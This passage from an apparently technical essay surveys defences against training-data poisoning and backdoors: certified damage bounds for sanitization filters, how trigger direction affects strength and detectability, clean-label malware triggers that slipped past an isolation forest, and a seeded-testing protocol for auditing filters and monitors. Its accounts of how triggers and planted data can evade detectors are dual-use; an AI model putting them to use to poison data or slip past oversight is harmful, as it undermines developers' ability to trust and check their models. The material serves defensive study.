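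Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filter the true class centres, which a real defender would not know. With planted examples amounting to 30% of the clean ones, they certified an error rate of at most 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s and 10% for dogs and fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed either error rate above 4%. But on IMDB film reviews, planting 3% raised the error from 12% to 23% with the same kind of filter. They attribute this to the reviews' many features, mostly irrelevant, which give an adversary a lot of room to plant harmful examples that the filter accepts. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, compared with 784 pixels in each digit image.

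These certificates are approximate because they assume that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't remove much useful clean data. They also depend heavily on the filter. The dogs-and-fish dataset was moderately vulnerable to a 3% attack in experiments by Suya and colleagues, who used no filter, but it resisted a 30% attack when the filter used the true centres.

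A filter that learns the centres from contaminated data is much weaker. When 30% of the data was planted, the error reached 40% for the digits and 22% for dogs and fish, because the planted examples moved the centres and so shifted the permitted region. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both datasets when at most 5% was planted. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later found in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) that attacks designed to evade the filters could raise the error on film reviews to 29%.

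The certificate for the digits bounds the damage from planted examples without predicting whether the filter will detect them. It shows only that the classifier would remain fairly accurate even if every planted example passed the filter. That may be enough for someone who just needs a working classifier, but it doesn't help an auditor find out whether anyone tampered with the data. It also offers little protection against backdoors, because a backdoored model can have a normal error rate until the trigger appears.

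### Which triggers work, and whether they are visible

How clean data varies also affects how strong a trigger has to be. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, analyse triggers that shift every planted example by the same vector. If the clean data is normally distributed, a trigger of a given length works best in the direction where the data varies least. The length required in that direction grows only as √(log n), where n is the size of the training set, so going from a thousand examples to a million raises it by about 40%. When the clean data doesn't vary in some direction, a shift of any size in that direction is sufficient if the model is flexible enough to use it.

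The simulation fits the theory but can't fully confirm it. The most effective trigger pointed in the direction of least variance, but that direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two classes, which could have contributed to the trigger's effectiveness. On CIFAR-10, three of the four real attacks examined made their largest relative changes in features with low variance.

A small trigger in a low-variance direction might still be easy to see, because ordinary data rarely strays that way. A formula in Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, makes it possible to check. They analyse a simple model, a single artificial neuron trained on normally distributed data. Let v be the trigger's direction, Σ the covariance of the clean data within each class, and ε the planted share of the class that the adversary alters. The required length α satisfies

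α × √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) = (c/ε)^(1/4),

where c depends on the desired success rate and on how well separated the classes are. Along a direction where the clean data has standard deviation σ, the square root is 1/σ, so the required length is proportional to σ. (Seddik and Seddik describe high-variance directions as the cheaper ones for an attacker, but their formula implies the opposite.)

The left side of the formula is the trigger's length in units of the data's natural variation, which is the same quantity d that determines how well the ideal test can detect a shift. In this model, small triggers are therefore visible in exactly the directions where they work. An adversary can shorten the trigger by choosing a low-variance direction, but this doesn't make it harder for the ideal test to detect.

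Suppose a clean classifier is right 93% of the time and the adversary wants the trigger to work 90% of the time. Then c is about 12.6, and with ε = 1%, d must be about 6. At a 1% false positive rate, the ideal test would catch more than 99.9% of the planted examples. With ε = 0.01%, d must be about 19, so using fewer planted examples makes each one easier to detect.

The ideal test requires the trigger's direction, which a real defender usually doesn't know. With 1,024 features, a detector that uses overall Mahalanobis distance would catch only about 6% of planted examples with d = 6. Checking 1,024 uncorrelated directions one at a time, with the same total false positive rate, would catch about 94% if the trigger lay along one of them. A trigger spread over many directions would be much harder to find this way.

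Experiments on malware show that a trigger's strength can be only weakly related to its visibility in real data. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) planted triggers in 1% of the training data for a malware classifier. Each trigger was a fixed set of values for certain features, added to harmless programs that were correctly labeled. The researchers then ran an isolation forest set to flag 2% of the data.

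In the setting where the attacks were strongest, making triggers resemble harmless programs reduced the attack's success rate far less than it reduced the filter's detection rate. Triggers made of rare values worked 98% of the time, and the filter caught every planted item. Triggers made of values that occur together naturally in harmless programs worked 87% of the time, and triggers made of values taken from typical harmless programs worked 43% of the time. The filter caught none of either kind.

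One likely reason for the difference from the normal model is that the attack and the filter depend on different backgrounds. The trigger has to stand out among malware for the classifier to learn it as a sign of harmless software. The filter has to detect it among harmless programs, where the same values may be common. Utomo and colleagues changed only the feature tables and did not check that the altered programs would run.

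### Testing with planted seeds

The most direct way to estimate a detector's true positive rate is to plant harmless items, called seeds, and count how many it catches. Airports test baggage screeners this way. The X-ray system inserts pre-recorded images of weapons into pictures of real luggage and records whether the screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one airport caught 88% of these images on average.

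A similar test for a data filter or a monitor could work as follows:

1. Divide the ordinary data into subgroups, for example by language, source, topic and length.
2. Fix the detector's threshold before the test.
3. Create several types of seed, from obvious ones such as a made-up word to subtle ones such as a slight bias in word choice. Vary the seeds within each type, since 60 near-copies provide little more evidence than one.
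4. Plant seeds of every type in every subgroup and keep a secret list of them. Put them through the whole process, including any removal of duplicates.
5. For each type and subgroup, calculate the share of seeds flagged and the share of comparable ordinary items flagged.
6. Report the lowest true positive rate, with its margin of error, alongside the average.
7. Remove every seed before training a model on the data.

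Without the comparison with ordinary items in step 5, the web filters that Graf and colleagues tested would look excellent, even though they discarded nearly every page whether or not it contained planted text.

### How many seeds to plant

The formula for the size of an auditor's random sample works here too. If the detector catches none of the n seeds in a subgroup, the highest true positive rate t that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

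t = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a detector catches none of 60 seeds, the defender can be 95% confident that it would catch less than 4.9% of such items. If it caught none of 10 seeds, that upper bound would be 26%, and with none of 300 it would be 1%. By the same calculation, if the detector catches all 60, the defender can be 95% confident that its true positive rate for seeds of that kind is above about 95%.

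Results in between are less precise. Catching 30 of 60 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 37% to 63%. When the defender compares many subgroups, the lowest measured rate is partly bad luck. If the true rate were 50% in each of 20 subgroups, the lowest measured rate would typically be around 38%. The defender can retest the worst subgroup with new seeds, or plant more from the start. To show that a rate is below 5% while keeping the chance of any false claim across 20 subgroups at 5%, the defender would need 117 seeds in each subgroup instead of about 60.

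If each of 20 subgroups gets 60 seeds of each of four types, the total is 4,800 seeds. That is a tiny addition to a large training corpus, although writing realistic seeds could take a lot of work. Small subgroups may also have room for only a few seeds before the seeds change what is normal there.

### When the adversary does not resemble the seeds

The main objection to seeded tests is that a real adversary can plant something different from the seeds. The text filters that Draganov and colleagues tested caught every made-up word but hardly any of the biased answers. A defender who used only made-up words as seeds would have concluded that the filters were nearly perfect. The malware filter would have passed a test seeded with rare values just as easily.

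A test result carries over to a real attack only to the extent that the attack resembles the seeds. If TV is the total variation distance between seeds and real planted items, measured on the detector's features, then

|true positive rate on the attack − true positive rate on the seeds| ≤ TV.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of seeds and real attack items is 0.1, a detector that catches 95% of the seeds will catch at least 85% of the real items. If the distributions don't overlap, the distance is 1 and the test guarantees no minimum catch rate for real items. The defender can't measure this distance without examples of the attack.

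Seeds can also be unrealistic in ways that make them easier to notice. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the airport's test images. After adjusting for how they sampled the images, they found that 34% showed a visible flaw or an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. The researchers warn that screeners could learn to spot flaws in the test images instead of weapons. A high hit rate would then partly reflect how well screeners recognise test images.

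A defender can check for this problem by measuring the leakage between seeds and ordinary items. The two samples should be the same size, because *Local overlap reduction procedure for dynamic ensemble selection* (2022) notes that the neighbour measure ignores class frequencies, which can inflate the scores of a rare class. For example, if 0.2% of items are seeds, about 83% of a seed's neighbours will be ordinary even when its feature values are 100 times as common among seeds as among ordinary items.

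With equal samples that are large enough, the average leakage L limits the distance between seeds and ordinary items. By the Cover–Hart inequality, a classic result about nearest neighbours,

1 − 2L ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − 2L).

A leakage of 0.45 means that TV is between 0.1 and 0.32, so these seeds are a hard test for any detector that uses the same features. When leakage is near 0, the seeds stand out clearly, and catching them proves little about subtler attacks. The defender can therefore use leakage to choose seeds that cover a range of difficulty, without guessing what the adversary will do.

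Using several types of seed therefore reduces the objection but can't remove it, because a high detection rate is only evidence about attacks like the seeds. A low rate shows that the detector misses a specific kind of item, but the defender should still check whether items of that kind could do any harm. Seeds too weak to affect a model might go undetected because they are so close to ordinary data.

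### Predictions that hold against an informed adversary

An adversary who knows the detector will look for content it misses, so the defender learns little from the average true positive rate across subgroups and more from the lowest. If the detector catches 5% of one type of seed in legal documents, and similar items could carry a working attack, the adversary can plant those and expect at most about 5% to be caught. The adversary may also find content that the detector catches even less often. Apart from sampling error, the lowest measured rate is therefore the most the defender can count on.

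Predictions about false alarms are more reliable than predictions about misses because they depend only on ordinary items. Knowing the threshold doesn't let an adversary change how often ordinary short answers exceed it. But the adversary could affect the false alarm rate by contaminating the calibration data or changing the mix of traffic.

High leakage remains a valid warning as long as the detector uses the same features, because the adversary can't separate ordinary classes that already overlap. Low leakage doesn't guarantee detection, because the adversary can imitate an ordinary class. Similarly, a steganography analyst's prediction of low regret applies only to the source it was made for, and the sender can switch to another source.

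The worst-case bounds on damage are the strongest of these predictions because they assume an adversary who knows the clean data, the filter and the training method. If their assumptions hold, no choice of planted examples can do more damage than the bounds allow. But the bounds cover only linear classifiers and overall error, and Steinhardt and colleagues needed the clean data to compute them. They recommend using the bounds to compare defences at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean, because a defender who has only a possibly poisoned dataset can't calculate the same guarantee for it.
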